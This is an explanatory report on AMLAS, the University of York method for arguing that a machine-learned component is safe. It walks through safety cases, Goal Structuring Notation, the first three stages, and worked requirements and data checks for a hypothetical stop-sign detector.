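# AMLAS: building a safety case for a machine-learned component

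## Safety cases, machine-learned components and the origins of AMLAS

AMLAS, short for Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems, is a method for arguing that a machine-learned part of a larger system is safe enough for its job. Such a part might find pedestrians in a car's camera images or spot signs of cancer in X-rays. A group at the University of York published the method as a guidance document in February 2021. Its six stages run alongside the ordinary development of the part, from the first safety requirements to deployment. Each stage sets out activities for the engineers, names the documents and data that the activities produce, and supplies a template argument to fill in. The completed templates form a safety case, which is a written argument backed by evidence.

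### Learning from examples instead of a specification

Most of the parts that AMLAS deals with come from supervised learning. Developers collect examples, each consisting of an input x and the right answer y, called a label. For a road-sign detector, x is a camera image and y records which signs appear in it and where. Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems*, the journal account of AMLAS, write the training set as

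T = (x₁, y₁), (x₂, y₂), … (xₙ, yₙ)

and assume that some unknown function f produced every label, so that y = f(x). Nobody can write f down. The aim is to find another function, h, that approximates it. The function h contains adjustable numbers, its parameters, and training alters them to shrink the loss, a measure of how far h's outputs lie from the right answers.

A small loss on the training examples is not enough, because a function that merely memorised them would achieve it too. Developers want h to generalise, which means it should also work on inputs not used in training. This is hard for images. One high-definition colour frame holds 1,920 × 1,080 pixels with three colour values each, or over six million numbers, so any training set covers a tiny fraction of what a car's camera might see.

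This way of working does not fit the usual methods of software assurance. Developers of a conventional braking program start from a specification of what the program must do, refine it into a design and then into code, and check each level against the one above. A sign detector has no detailed specification to check against, because its developers gathered pictures of stop signs instead of writing down what a stop sign looks like in the rain. Ashmore, Calinescu and Paterson (2019) concluded in *Assuring the Machine Learning Lifecycle* that the data encode the requirements, and that any safety argument therefore has to deal with the data explicitly.

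The standard tests also lose much of their value. In *Assuring the Safety of Machine Learning for Pedestrian Detection at Crossings*, Gauerhof, Hawkins and colleagues (2020) pointed out that ISO 26262, the car industry's main standard for the safety of electronics and software, did not consider machine-learned models. They added that modified condition/decision coverage, a common measure of test thoroughness, does not apply to neural networks. It requires testers to show that each condition in each branching decision of a program can change the outcome by itself. A neural network's code has hardly any such decisions and performs much the same calculations for every image. The network's behaviour depends on its learned numbers, so testers could execute every line of code without finding out whether it recognises a stop sign in fog.

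### Hazards, safety requirements and safety cases

In safety engineering, a hazard is a system condition that could lead to harm, such as a car entering a junction at speed when it should have stopped. A model's wrong output becomes a hazard only through a chain of events in the rest of the system, and the links are not always obvious. Paterson and colleagues describe a detector that correctly recognises a sign meant for vehicles leaving a motorway but places it in the wrong position. If the car then stops abruptly on the main carriageway, it may cause a crash.

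A safety requirement is a condition that the system, or one part of it, must meet to keep the risk from a hazard acceptable. Safety engineers find the hazards, estimate the risks, write requirements for the whole system and allocate these to its parts. AMLAS takes the requirements for the whole system as input, and its first stage is to identify the requirements allocated to the machine-learned part.

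A safety case is the argument that the requirements are the right ones and that the system meets them. *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021), version 1 of the method, adopts a common definition: a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe for a given application in a given operating environment. The application and environment matter because a detector that is safe in a slow shuttle on a private road may be unsafe in a car on a motorway, even with the same software.

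Regulators and standards bodies in nuclear energy, medical devices and air-traffic control already require safety cases. Paterson and colleagues think the format suits machine learning because the field has no settled safety practice. When engineers agree on what works, a developer can follow the agreed practices and show that it did so, but without that agreement it has to explain why its own choices are good enough. The drawback is that somebody must judge the explanation, and a safety case is valid only as long as its assumptions are true.

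### Goal Structuring Notation

AMLAS presents its arguments in Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), a standard way of drawing a safety argument as a diagram. The main claim is at the top, and lines lead down through smaller claims to the evidence.

*Assurance Argument Patterns and Processes for Machine Learning in Safety-Related Systems*, by Picardi, Paterson and colleagues, describes a hypothetical component that identifies medical conditions from scans taken in UK hospitals. The hospitals use four models of MRI machine, so the data must include scans from all four. The requirement and the evidence in this table come from that example; the other entries show how an engineer might complete the argument.

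| GSN element | What it holds | In the MRI example |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | A claim | The training data cover the MRI machines in UK hospitals |
| Context | Information that fixes what the claim means | The list of the four models in use |
| Strategy | The way a goal breaks down into smaller goals | Argue for each model of machine separately |
| Justification | The reason why a step is appropriate | Images differ from one model of machine to another |
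| Assumption | Something the argument takes as true without showing it | No hospital will introduce a fifth model |
| Solution | A pointer to the evidence | A count of the training scans from each machine |

If a hospital buys a fifth model, the count of scans is still accurate, but the conclusion no longer follows. Writing the assumption down gives a reviewer the chance to spot this.

GSN also has markers for unfinished work. A goal marked *undeveloped* still lacks support. An element marked *uninstantiated* has blanks in its text, written in curly brackets, as in "{model} satisfies {safety requirements}". A whole argument with such blanks is called an argument pattern, and instantiating it means filling in the blanks with the facts and evidence of one system. Patterns save effort and spread good practice, though Paterson and colleagues warn that reusing an argument where it does not fit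 can be dangerous.

The assurance claim point, another mark that is important in AMLAS, shows where a separate argument must justify confidence in a step. In the MRI example, an engineer could attach one to the list of machines, because someone has to show that the list is complete.

### From a survey to a method

AMLAS grew out of the Assuring Autonomy International Programme at the University of York, which John McDermid directed. According to the university, Lloyd's Register Foundation, an engineering safety charity, pledged £10 million and the university added £2 million. The programme ran from 2018 to 2023 and funded 26 demonstrator projects around the world, according to the university's *The Assuring Autonomy International Programme*.

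The groundwork for AMLAS was the 2019 survey by Ashmore and two co-authors. They divided the life of a machine-learned component into four stages (data management, model learning, model verification and model deployment) and reviewed more than two decades of research to find methods that could provide safety evidence at each. They also listed the properties that the products of each stage should have. Data, for instance, should be relevant, complete, balanced and accurate. The list gave engineers targets, but it did not show them how to argue that a particular product was safe.

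The safety argument in AMLAS came from work by Picardi and colleagues. In 2019, Picardi and three others drafted an argument pattern for models that help diagnose retinal disease. The 2020 paper expanded it into a set of patterns with a process for producing the evidence. Its top claim concerns the model's safety requirements, and performance matters only to the extent that those requirements call for it. The claim is supported by six assurance claim points, which cover areas such as the requirements, the data and the test results. At each point, the developers must show which activities gave the product its desired properties. The paper also separates the development team from an assurance team, which keeps its own test data hidden from the developers and looks for rare and difficult cases. The paper is weakest on deployment, which it covers in a few paragraphs and otherwise leaves to future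 research.

Gauerhof and colleagues, a team from York and the engineering company Bosch, then tried the process on a more realistic problem. They began with the requirement that a car stop at a crossing if a pedestrian is crossing. From this they derived a requirement that the object detector, when the car is 50 metres from the crossing, identify the pedestrians on or near it in their correct positions. They also derived requirements on the data and compared these with JAAD, a public collection of driving videos.

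JAAD fell well short. Its videos came from North America and Eastern Europe, but the car was supposed to drive in the UK. They contained no fog, which the car was meant to cope with, and most of the pedestrians were far closer than 50 metres. The team also measured the miss rate of a neural network trained on JAAD, which is the share of pedestrians it failed to find, averaged over different false-alarm rates. The miss rate was 29% for all pedestrians more than 50 pixels tall in the image, and 47% for those between 50 and 75 pixels.

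None of this surprised the team, and nobody was proposing to put that network in a car. The useful result was a list of which images were missing. Because the requirements are explicit, an outsider can also check them. The 50-metre figure is based on a car that travels at 60 km/h and slows by about 20 km/h every second under comfortable braking. At that rate, the car stops in three seconds and about 25 metres, so half the distance is a margin that the paper does not explain.

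Version 1 of AMLAS followed in February 2021. It has 17 activities and 34 lettered artefacts, which are the documents, data sets, models and results that the activities use or produce. It adds an opening stage to the 2020 process that links the component to the hazards of the whole system, and it develops deployment into a full stage with its own argument pattern.

The University of York launched AMLAS on 4 February 2021, the date on its announcement, *AAIP launches new guidance to assure the safety of machine learned components* (2021). However, York's home page for the method, *Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)*, gives the launch year as 2022. In February 2022, York announced an interactive version of the guidance in *New assuring autonomy guidance website launched* (2022). Its March press release, *New process to help tech firms develop safer AI* (2022),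 presented AMLAS to the public as new, which probably explains the discrepancy. York released a free software tool in May, as reported in its *AAIP launches AMLAS tool to support use of leading methodology* (2022).

In April 2024 York and the Foundation launched the Centre for Assuring Autonomy as a successor to the programme. The University of York's *Centre for Assuring Autonomy* describes it as a £10 million partnership. Paterson and colleagues published the peer-reviewed account in *Reliability Engineering and System Safety* in 2025. It describes 18 activities and a rewritten deployment stage.

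York does not appear to have issued a newer version in 2026. In August its AMLAS page listed none, and the available software tool was still the first version, from May 2022. *Safety Case Patterns for VLA-based driving systems*, a March 2026 paper on cars steered by models that combine vision, language and action, lists AMLAS among current methods and mentions no later edition.

### The six stages

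The letters in this table come from version 1. Each stage also has its own argument pattern as an input, which the engineers fill in at the end of the stage.

| Stage | Purpose | Main inputs | Main outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Safety assurance scoping | Establish what the system needs from the component | System safety requirements [A]; descriptions of the environment [B], system [C] and component [D] | Safety requirements allocated to the component [E] |
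| 2. Safety requirements | Translate these into properties of the model | Allocated requirements [E] | ML safety requirements [H]; validation results [J] |
| 3. Data management | Specify, collect and check the data | ML safety requirements [H] | Development data [N]; internal test data [O]; verification data [P]; validation results [S] |
| 4. Model learning | Train a model and test it in-house | ML safety requirements [H]; development data [N]; internal test data [O] | ML model [V]; internal test results |
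| 5. Model verification | Test the model independently on unseen data | ML safety requirements [H]; verification data [P]; ML model [V] | Verification results |
| 6. Model deployment | Show that the component stays safe inside the real system | System safety requirements [A]; descriptions of the environment [B] and system [C]; ML model [V] | Integrated component; integration test results [FF] |

In AMLAS, the model is the learned function, such as a neural network, and the component is that model running on its actual hardware and software. Stages 2 to 5 mostly concern the model, and Stage 6 returns to the component.

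Engineers may need to return to earlier stages in the table. For example, if verification shows that the detector fails in low sun, they may have to collect more images, retrain the detector, or reconsider the requirement. The six completed patterns form one argument, whose top claim is that the component satisfies its allocated safety requirements in the defined environment.

### What AMLAS covers

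AMLAS is mainly for off-line supervised learning, in which training ends before the model goes into service. According to Version 1, parts of the guidance may also benefit other kinds of machine learning, and *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* (2025) adapts the method to systems that learn by trial and error. Paterson and colleagues say they have in mind traditional models, such as image classifiers, rather than large language models and other generative AI.

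The method also covers only the component. System safety requirements, including the acceptable level of risk, must come from domain experts, regulations or a separate safety analysis. The first argument pattern in Version 1 includes the assumption that the requirements allocated to the component are correct. This division of labour is reasonable, since a team training a sign detector cannot also analyse the brakes. But a car can still be dangerous even if the AMLAS safety case for its component is flawless. If the hazard analysis never considered signs on motorway exits, the six stages may not reveal the omission.

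York published separate guidance for the system level, SACE (Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems in Complex Environments), in August 2022. *The Safety of Autonomy* (McDermid, Calinescu and colleagues, 2024) describes SACE's eight phases, which run from defining the operating context to verifying the whole system. Engineers use AMLAS in the fifth phase, when they break the design down into its elements.

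## Stages 1 and 2: turning system hazards into requirements on the model

The first two stages of AMLAS start with a safety requirement for a whole system, such as the requirement that a car stop at stop signs, and end with numerical requirements that a trained model can meet or fail. The hardest of their five activities is Activity 3, in which engineers restate the component's requirements in terms that a machine-learning developer can measure.

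### Allocating requirements to the component

Activity 1 starts from four documents. The system safety requirements [A] come from the hazard analysis, which must identify the specific component failures that could contribute to a hazard. Hawkins and colleagues add that engineers can use an existing system as a benchmark for acceptable risk. The other three documents describe the operating environment [B], the system and its architecture [C], and the component's role and interfaces [D].

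The descriptions matter because the same model can need different requirements in different places. Hawkins and colleagues mention models that predict which COVID-19 patients in intensive care will die. These models are highly sensitive to each hospital's admission criteria, which vary with demand and capacity, so the environment description would have to record those criteria. For a cancer-screening model, the component description has to list the permitted X-ray machines and their configurations, much as the GSN example lists MRI machines.

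Engineers use the four documents to write the safety requirements allocated to the component [E]. These requirements would be the same if a conventional program did the job, and they do not mention neural networks, training data or accuracy scores.

The allocation depends on what else in the system could catch a mistake. Suppose a car has both a camera and a digital map of stop signs, and each misses one sign in 100. If the misses are independent, both will miss the same sign only one time in 10,000, so the camera's detector can have a looser requirement than it would need alone. But we need evidence that the misses are independent, because a temporary sign at roadworks may be missing from the map and also look unlike the signs in the detector's training data. *Mind the Gaps* (Burton, Habli and colleagues, 2019) points out that redundancy is also expensive because it requires many more components.

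A person can also act as a backup. A screening model can have a looser requirement if an independent clinician actually checks every result. Automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output too readily, weakens this safeguard. Burton and colleagues describe the problem for AI Clinician, a system that recommends treatment for sepsis patients in intensive care. The system is less useful if doctors form their own opinion every time, but if they accept its recommendations blindly, it is in effect making the treatment decisions.

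In Activity 2, engineers fill in the first argument pattern. Its top claim, G1.1, is that the component satisfies its allocated safety requirements in the defined environment, with documents [B] to [E] attached as context. The argument splits into two branches, one for developing the component and one for deploying it. The top claim also carries an assumption, A1.1, that the allocated requirements are correct. Hawkins and colleagues say the evidence for this assumption belongs in the safety case for the whole system.

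### Three requirements for a stop-sign detector

Paterson and colleagues illustrate the stages with a hypothetical detector that finds stop signs in a car's video feed. The detector draws a rectangle, called a bounding box, around each object in a frame and labels it. A database tracks the objects from frame to frame, and a decision component uses this information to control the car.

The team describes how to turn the rule that the car must obey stop signs into a requirement on the detector. Engineers first decide how many missed signs per 1,000 miles are acceptable, perhaps by comparison with a careful and competent human driver. They divide that by the number of signs the car will meet in that distance to get an acceptable probability of missing any one sign. Because the camera records each sign in many frames, they also work out in how many of those frames the detector must find the sign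 for the car to respond safely. The car's top speed and worst-case braking determine how far away the detector must be able to detect a sign.

Paterson and colleagues do not show the calculation, but they arrive at three requirements:

- SR1: The detector shall find any stop sign on the car's planned path, and place it correctly, in 95% of the frames in which a sign is within 80 metres.
- SR2: The probability of reporting a stop sign that does not exist on the planned route shall be below 1% in each frame.
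- SR3: The detector shall place stop signs within 1.2 metres of their true position.

SR2 is there because a car that brakes for no reason may be hit from behind or may prompt other drivers to overtake suddenly. The camera in the pedestrian study by Gauerhof and colleagues took 30 frames per second, so a 1% limit still allows a false detection about every three seconds, or more than 1,000 an hour. The car would be usable only if the decision component ignored isolated detections and false ones rarely occurred in consecutive frames.

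### The semantic gap

In Activity 3, engineers translate the allocated requirements into ML safety requirements [H]. Burton and colleagues call the underlying difficulty the semantic gap, the difference between what people intend a system to do and the explicit specification developers build from. They say the gap arises because the environment is too complex and changeable to describe fully, the system itself is complex and unpredictable, and the system takes over decisions that people used to make.

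Stop signs illustrate the third cause. Suppose a lorry ahead is carrying a stop sign to a building site, with the sign facing backwards. A human driver knows to ignore it, but under SR1 it is a stop sign on the car's planned path, so the detector should find it. Nobody intended the car to stop in this case, but the people who wrote the requirement did not consider signs being carried by lorries.

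The gap remains when a model learns from data. Burton and colleagues point out that developers no longer have to define a pedestrian, but must instead show that the learned behaviour matches the intention, which is just as hard. A model might give an object an 83% probability of being a pedestrian in one frame and 26% in the next, even though a person could not tell the frames apart.

Hawkins and colleagues require at least two kinds of ML safety requirement. Performance requirements set thresholds on measured results, and robustness requirements cover inputs that differ somewhat from the training data. They warn that mistakes of the same kind can affect safety differently. Reading a 40 mph sign as 30 mph is less serious than reading it as 70 mph, yet a plain accuracy score counts each as one error. Turning system hazards into model requirements can also reveal failures that nobody considered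 at the system level, which engineers then have to report back to the system safety assessment.

### How mean average precision works

Paterson and colleagues propose a single performance requirement for the detector, MLR1: the mean average precision in detecting a stop sign shall be no less than 0.90. Mean average precision is a standard measure in object detection and takes several steps to calculate.

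Testers first compare each predicted box with the true box that a person drew around the object. The intersection over union is the area the boxes share divided by the total area they cover. It is 1 for a perfect match and 0 for boxes that do not overlap. If two boxes are the same size but one is shifted sideways by a fifth of its width, the result is 0.8/1.2, or about 0.67. Testers choose a minimum value, often 0.5, and count a detection as correct if it reaches that minimum.

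They then count the correct detections (true positives, TP), the false ones (false positives, FP) and the missed objects (false negatives, FN), and calculate two ratios:

precision = TP / (TP + FP)

recall = TP / (TP + FN)

Suppose the test images contain 100 stop signs and the detector draws 96 boxes, of which 90 are correct. Its precision is 90/96, or about 94%, and its recall is 90%.

Both ratios depend on the confidence threshold. The detector gives each box a confidence score, and the system discards boxes that score below the threshold. A lower threshold lets through more real signs, but usually more false ones too. Testers therefore calculate precision and recall at every threshold and plot one against the other. The area under this curve is the average precision. The mean average precision is its mean over all object classes, and in some benchmarks also over several values of the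 minimum intersection over union. MLR1 concerns only one class, so there is nothing to average over classes, and it does not specify a minimum intersection over union.

### Checking MLR1 against the original requirements

Paterson and colleagues describe mean average precision as a weighted combination of SR1, SR2 and SR3. They say developers must show that meeting the 0.90 threshold is enough to satisfy all three. This is difficult because the measure summarises performance over many confidence thresholds, while the car uses only one.

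A detector could find the sign in 90% of the frames that contain one, miss it in the other 10% at any threshold, and make no false detections. Its average precision would be exactly 0.90, so it would pass MLR1. But it would fail SR1, which requires 95%.

The trouble with SR2 is that precision depends on the mix of test images. Suppose a detector finds the stop sign in 95% of frames that contain one and falsely reports one in 1% of frames that do not. On a test set with 100 frames of each kind, it makes 95 correct detections and one false one, so its precision is 99%. If only one frame in 100 on the road contains a stop sign, the same detector makes 95 correct detections and 99 false ones in 10,000 frames, and its precision drops to 49%. A good score on the first test set is therefore a poor guide to how often the car will see signs that are not there.

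SR3 is in metres, but intersection over union compares boxes in an image. To connect them, Paterson and colleagues suggest estimating distances from the development images and showing that boxes that fail MLR1 also violate SR3. This is the wrong way round, because it would show that MLR1 is not too strict, whereas safety requires that every box that passes MLR1 is within 1.2 metres of the sign.

Some geometry suggests this may not be true. For a sign 75 centimetres wide and 80 metres away, with a minimum intersection over union of 0.5, a box of the right size can be off to one side by a third of its width and still pass. This error is only 25 centimetres at the sign, well within the limit. But a correctly centred box can also pass if it is nearly 30% too small in each dimension. If the car judged distance from the size of the box, it would place the sign about 113 metres away. Another sensor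 or a map could supply the distance, but SR3 would then no longer be a requirement on the detector alone.

A more direct translation would set limits on missed and false detections at the confidence threshold the car uses. Version 1 of AMLAS has examples closer to this, such as finding a feature's position to within five pixels. MLR1 also relies too much on a single measure, which Hawkins and colleagues warn against in version 1 because a system can meet the target and still behave in ways nobody intended.

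### Missed frames that come together

Even a direct limit on missed frames doesn't specify how the misses are distributed. In an example invented for this report, a car approaches a stop sign at 20 metres per second (72 km/h) with a camera that takes 30 frames per second. It covers the last 80 metres in four seconds, so the detector gets 120 frames. Two detectors each succeed in 95% of frames.

The first one misses frames at random, about six of the 120 on a typical approach. The chance that it misses any particular run of ten frames is 0.05¹⁰, or about one in ten trillion. The decision component has plenty of detections, and the car stops.

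The second detector finds 19 out of 20 signs in every frame but misses the twentieth in all 120 frames, perhaps because the paint has faded, and the car drives into the junction. If there are 100 stop signs in 1,000 miles, the car will fail to stop at five of them.

Both detectors have 95% recall over all frames, but only the second is dangerous. SR1 could mean 95% of the frames for each sign, which the second detector fails, or 95% of all frames with a sign, which it passes. MLR1 doesn't resolve this ambiguity because it sets no separate threshold for each sign. Real detectors probably fall between these two detectors, because consecutive frames are almost identical and whatever hid the sign in one is likely to hide it in the next.

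Gauerhof and colleagues dealt with this in their pedestrian study by requiring that the detector miss no object in more than one in five frames of an image sequence. The limit applies to each object, so a detector that missed a particular pedestrian in every frame would fail, although one miss in five sounds more lenient than 95%. They could tolerate occasional misses because the next component in their system ignored changes that lasted a single frame.

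Shahbeigi, Hawkins and colleagues (2025), in *A Case Study on Defining Traceable Machine Learning Safety Requirements*, limit consecutive errors in a system that keeps a car in its lane on a US highway. The probability that the error in the car's estimated sideways position exceeds 0.66 metres for more than 143 frames in a row must be no higher than 4.7 × 10⁻⁹ per hour. The team treats systematic failures separately. These recur whenever the model receives certain inputs, as with the faded sign, so a low average failure rate does not protect against them. Developers must eliminate these failures, and must repeat the safety process if they find a reproducible failure during validation.

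### Robustness over six features

The second ML safety requirement for the stop-sign detector, MLR2, is that MLR1 must hold over the following features and ranges:

| Feature | Values |
|---|---|
| Rain | None, low, medium, high |
| Fog | None, low, medium, high |
| Glare angle | None, 0, 30, 60 |
| Ambient light | Normal, bright, dark |
| Obscuration of the sign | None, 10%, 50% |
| Damage to the sign | None, minor, severe |

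Engineers choose the features by analysing which conditions are likely to affect the detector, and domain experts help set the ranges. The safety case has to justify the choice.

Several of these values need a definition before anyone can test them. If "high" fog means that visibility is down to 50 metres, no camera can see a sign 80 metres away, and training cannot make the detector satisfy SR1. The engineers would then have to return to the system level and either make the car slow down in fog or rule out driving in it. The table also leaves out the camera itself, although Hawkins and colleagues treat sensor failure as a robustness issue.

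It is also unclear whether the detector must reach 0.90 in each condition or only on all the images together. If only a few of the test images contain fog, good results in clear weather could hide very poor ones in fog. Testing every combination of conditions would avoid this, but the number of combinations causes problems in Stage 3.

Shahbeigi and colleagues handle robustness differently. They attach each performance requirement, with its threshold, to a written set of conditions that they call a partial operational domain. One might be a highway in sunshine and another the same highway in rain. Engineers keep adding such sets until together they cover all the conditions that affect the model.

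### Validating the requirements and completing the argument

In Activity 4, engineers check that the ML safety requirements preserve the intent of the allocated safety requirements and record the results [J]. One of the two common methods Hawkins and colleagues name is a review, in which domain experts read the documentation and judge whether a model that met the requirements would make the system safe. Reviewers could find problems like those with MLR1 using pencil and paper, before anyone trains a model.

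The other method is to simulate a system that meets the ML safety requirements in a range of driving scenarios. This doesn't need a trained detector, because a stand-in can make as many errors as the requirements allow. But the engineers have to decide when those errors occur. If the stand-in misses a random 5% of frames, the simulated car will stop at every sign. If it instead misses every frame of one sign in 20, the car will drive past that sign, even though the overall error rate is the same. Engineers who simulate only random errors could therefore approve an unsafe requirement.

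In Activity 5, engineers fill in the second argument pattern, which has five claims:

| Claim | What it states | What supports it |
|---|---|---|
| G2.1 | The model's development satisfies the allocated safety requirements | G2.2 and G2.3 |
| G2.2 | The model satisfies the ML safety requirements | G2.4 and G2.5, with separate arguments about the data and the learning process |
| G2.3 | The ML safety requirements are a valid translation of the allocated ones | Validation results [J] |
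| G2.4 | The model satisfies the performance requirements | Verification in Stage 5 |
| G2.5 | The model satisfies the robustness requirements | Verification in Stage 5 |

If G2.3 is false, a model can pass every test under G2.4 and G2.5 and still be unsafe. The stop-sign example contains no validation results for G2.3. The pattern also requires a written justification of the translation that identifies any allocated requirement the ML safety requirements do not fully cover. Response time is a typical case, because it depends on the computer that runs the model.

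### Methods for writing the requirements

AMLAS requires engineers to translate the requirements and justify the result, but gives them few methods for doing so. Shahbeigi and Hawkins (2025) make this criticism in a survey of the field, *Specifying Safety Requirements for Machine Learning Components in Autonomous Systems*, although Hawkins is the first author of AMLAS version 1. They found that most research on requirements and machine learning is about using AI to manage requirements. There is less research on requirements for machine-learned components, and most of it does not consider the component as part of a larger system.

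The survey also found no agreed definition of robustness and few practical ways to trace a model's behaviour back to the original requirements. Common metrics do not solve the problem, because neither high nor low recall is enough to show whether a model is safe. The labels that testers treat as correct can also be unreliable. In one experiment that Shahbeigi and Hawkins cite, people labelled a set of web pages twice, four weeks apart, and on average gave the same label only 81% of the time.

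Shahbeigi and Hawkins think a complete specification is impractical and recommend a partial one, supported by monitoring in operation. They also favour satisfaction arguments, which are written explanations of why meeting the lower-level requirements is enough to meet the higher-level one.

The lane-keeping case study tries to provide such links. It starts with a limit of 10⁻⁸ per hour on how often the car may leave its safe driving area and ends with thresholds for the model, including a recall above 0.910 and a precision above 0.995. Some of the links are hard to check. The team's analysis of persistent errors gave a required accuracy (the share of classifications that are right) of 0.973. The team then settled on 0.889, citing validation results and safeguards elsewhere in the system, and left the full derivation to a later paper.

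At least one link appears to be wrong. To match the 0.66-metre limit on sideways error, the case study requires the mean squared error of the detected lane positions to be below 0.66 metres. But squared errors are in square metres. A mean squared error of 0.66 square metres corresponds to a typical error of about 0.81 metres, so a model could meet the requirement with a typical error over the limit. Paterson and colleagues say one open question for AMLAS is how to define precise metrics for ML safety requirements.

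## Stage 3: specifying, generating and validating the data

Engineers can only get a neural network to work in fog by training it on suitable examples, so they have to turn the requirements from Stage 2 into requirements on the data. In Activity 6, they write these data requirements [L] and a report justifying them [M]. In Activity 7, they produce the data and log their decisions [Q]. In Activity 8, they check the data and record the results [S]. In Activity 9, they complete the data argument [T].

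### Relevance, completeness, accuracy and balance

The data requirements must cover four properties, which AMLAS takes from the 2019 survey by Ashmore and colleagues.

Relevance is how closely the data match the system and the environment in which the model will work. Hawkins and colleagues give the example of requiring every image to come from a camera positioned like the one on the car, which would rule out aerial photographs of roads.

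Completeness is how fully the data cover the conditions in the ML safety requirements. A car that drives at all hours might need images taken in sunlight, under cloud, under street lamps, and on rural roads lit by headlights.

Accuracy is how well the data, and especially the labels, match the truth. Sometimes the correct label depends on a convention. If a detector must place pedestrians to within 50 centimetres, the people labelling the images need to know which part of a pedestrian to use as the position. One rule in the guidance is to use the edge of the body closest to the road.

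Balance is how the examples are distributed among classes or groups. Hawkins and colleagues cite a DeepMind model for predicting acute kidney injury. Male patients supplied 93.6% of its training data, although doctors would use it for women too. According to *An empirical study on KDIGO-defined acute kidney injury prediction*, the imbalance made it hard to determine how well the model worked for women. That study's own models transferred between the sexes without trouble once the researchers had corrected for differences in how common the condition was, so the imbalance does not prove that the DeepMind model failed women.

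The 2025 version describes balance mainly as the number of examples of each class and covers other features under completeness. The kidney data could pass both checks on that reading because they included some women. Version 1 is clearer because it also applies balance to features such as gender, race and environmental conditions.

### How much wrong labels matter

To show the importance of accurate labels, Hawkins and colleagues cite a study of diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease that doctors diagnose from photographs of the retina. Three retinal specialists first settled the labels by majority vote, then by adjudication, discussing each disagreement until they reached a consensus. Hawkins and colleagues report that the same model made 30% fewer errors, in relative terms, after the switch to adjudication.

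In the 2017 preprint *Grader variability and the importance of reference standards*, Krause, Gulshan and colleagues used adjudicated labels to choose the model's settings and to test it, but not to train it. The study therefore does not show that training on better labels produces a better model. Specialists adjudicated 3,737 images for choosing the settings and 1,958 for the test, while the training set had about 1.7 million images. The 30% figure does not appear in the preprint.

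The preprint's results are still good evidence for careful labelling. The majority vote missed 11.9% of the cases of moderate or worse disease that the specialists found by adjudication. The team scored its models by the area under the ROC curve, which is the probability that a model ranks a random diseased image above a random healthy one. Its original model scored 0.991 against majority-vote labels but only 0.930 against adjudicated ones. Raising the image resolution barely changed the score against majority-vote labels (0.990) but clearly improved it against adjudicated ones (0.956). Developers relying on the majority vote would have had no reason to adopt the higher resolution.

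A small share of wrong labels can also distort a test. Wang, Han and colleagues examined 736,083 retinal images from a Chinese screening programme and estimated that 1.2% of the labels were wrong (*Impact of Gold-Standard Label Errors on Evaluating Performance of Deep Learning Models*, 2024). Correcting for these errors raised an unchanged model's measured sensitivity (the share of diseased images it caught) from 79.6% to 92.1%.

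The effect was so large because only 6% of the images had a positive label. The model appeared to have missed 9,339 diseased images, but about 5,900 of those did not show disease serious enough for a referral. Stop signs are also rare in driving footage, so a few wrong labels could have a similar effect on a detector's score. However, the ophthalmologists rechecked only images on which the model and the label disagreed. They could not find images where both were wrong, so the correction could only make the model look better.

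### Producing the data

Activity 7 has three parts. Collection means gathering new data or reusing an existing set. Preprocessing turns the raw data into something a model can learn from, for example by adding labels or filling in missing values. Augmentation adds artificial examples where real ones are too dangerous, expensive or rare to collect.

The team must explain the choices it made in each part in the data generation log. For example, a team building a model to predict heart disease might find that many patients have no recorded blood pressure. If it estimates the missing values from age, it would record the correlation that justifies this. If the data come from a simulator, the team must record the simulator's configuration so that others can reproduce the data.

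Augmentation can make a data set look richer than it is. In one example from Hawkins and colleagues, a model that reads chest X-rays must tolerate rotations of up to 15 degrees, so the developers rotate each image in steps of one degree. If they do this in both directions, they get 31,000 images, but still from only 1,000 X-rays. They also have to keep all the copies of an X-ray in the same data set, or they would test the model on images almost identical to those it learned from.

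The team produces three separate data sets. Developers build the model with the development data [N], which include what machine-learning researchers usually call training and validation data. They use the internal test data [O] to compare candidate models and decide whether one is ready for release. No one runs the model on the verification data [P] until the developers have made that decision.

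Unlike the developers, the people who collect the verification data look for realistic ways to make the model fail. Hawkins and colleagues describe a car using its high beams in fog, on a rainy day with ice on the road, as another vehicle approaches on the wrong side. A data set of normal driving would probably never include this, but it could happen.

The developers must not see these data. If they knew of an image that the detector got wrong, they could add it to the training set and find a model that gets it right. The detector might still fail on every similar image, and the test would no longer reveal this.

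### Five data requirements for the stop-sign detector

Paterson and colleagues write five data requirements for their detector and sketch how a team might answer each one in Activity 8:

| Data requirement | Answer |
|---|---|
| DR1: Images are sufficiently representative of those from the car's camera | The camera was different, but had comparable performance and identical resolution |
| DR2: All road signs in the images are signs found on UK roads | The images come from Germany, so the team must find and remove those with irrelevant signs |
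| DR3: Each bounding box contains the whole stop sign, even if something hides part of it | Trained staff drew the boxes, and the team checked a random sample |
| DR4: There are equal numbers of examples of each sign in the Highway Code | The team merged rare wildlife warnings into one class and discarded surplus speed-limit signs |
| DR5: There are examples of each viable combination of the features in MLR2 | There was too little heavy rain, so the team added synthetic images |

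These are brief illustrations, and a real safety case would include more detail. Even so, a sceptical reviewer should accept very few of them as written.

The answer to DR1 relies on resolution, but the size of a sign in the image also depends on the lens's field of view. In an image 1,920 pixels wide, a 75-centimetre sign at 80 metres is about 16 pixels across with a 60-degree field of view and about eight with a 100-degree one. "Comparable performance" may be meant to cover this difference, but the reviewer needs the measurements. The team could mount both cameras on one car, drive a route with plenty of signs, and compare the detector's results.

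The answer to DR2 is the least convincing. British and German stop signs are both red octagons with the word STOP, so the signs themselves are not much of a problem. But Germans drive on the right, and the signs usually stand on that side too. Removing a few images does not change the side of the road, the lane markings or the surroundings in the rest. Mirroring the images would move the signs to the left but also reverse the lettering. The team could satisfy the wording of DR2 with a data set that contains no British roads, so the requirement itself seems too weak. Under version 1, data for European roads should show the road furniture of the countries where the car will drive.

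The answer to DR3 is better, because training and random checks are sensible ways to control human error. The reviewer would want to know how many boxes the team checked and how many were wrong. If about 300 randomly chosen boxes contained no errors, the team could be 95% confident that fewer than 1% of all the boxes were wrong. According to the answer, staff learned to label partly hidden vehicles, although the requirement concerns signs. DR3 also sets no upper limit on the size of a box. A box around the entire image would contain the whole sign, but a detector trained on such boxes would be useless for locating signs.

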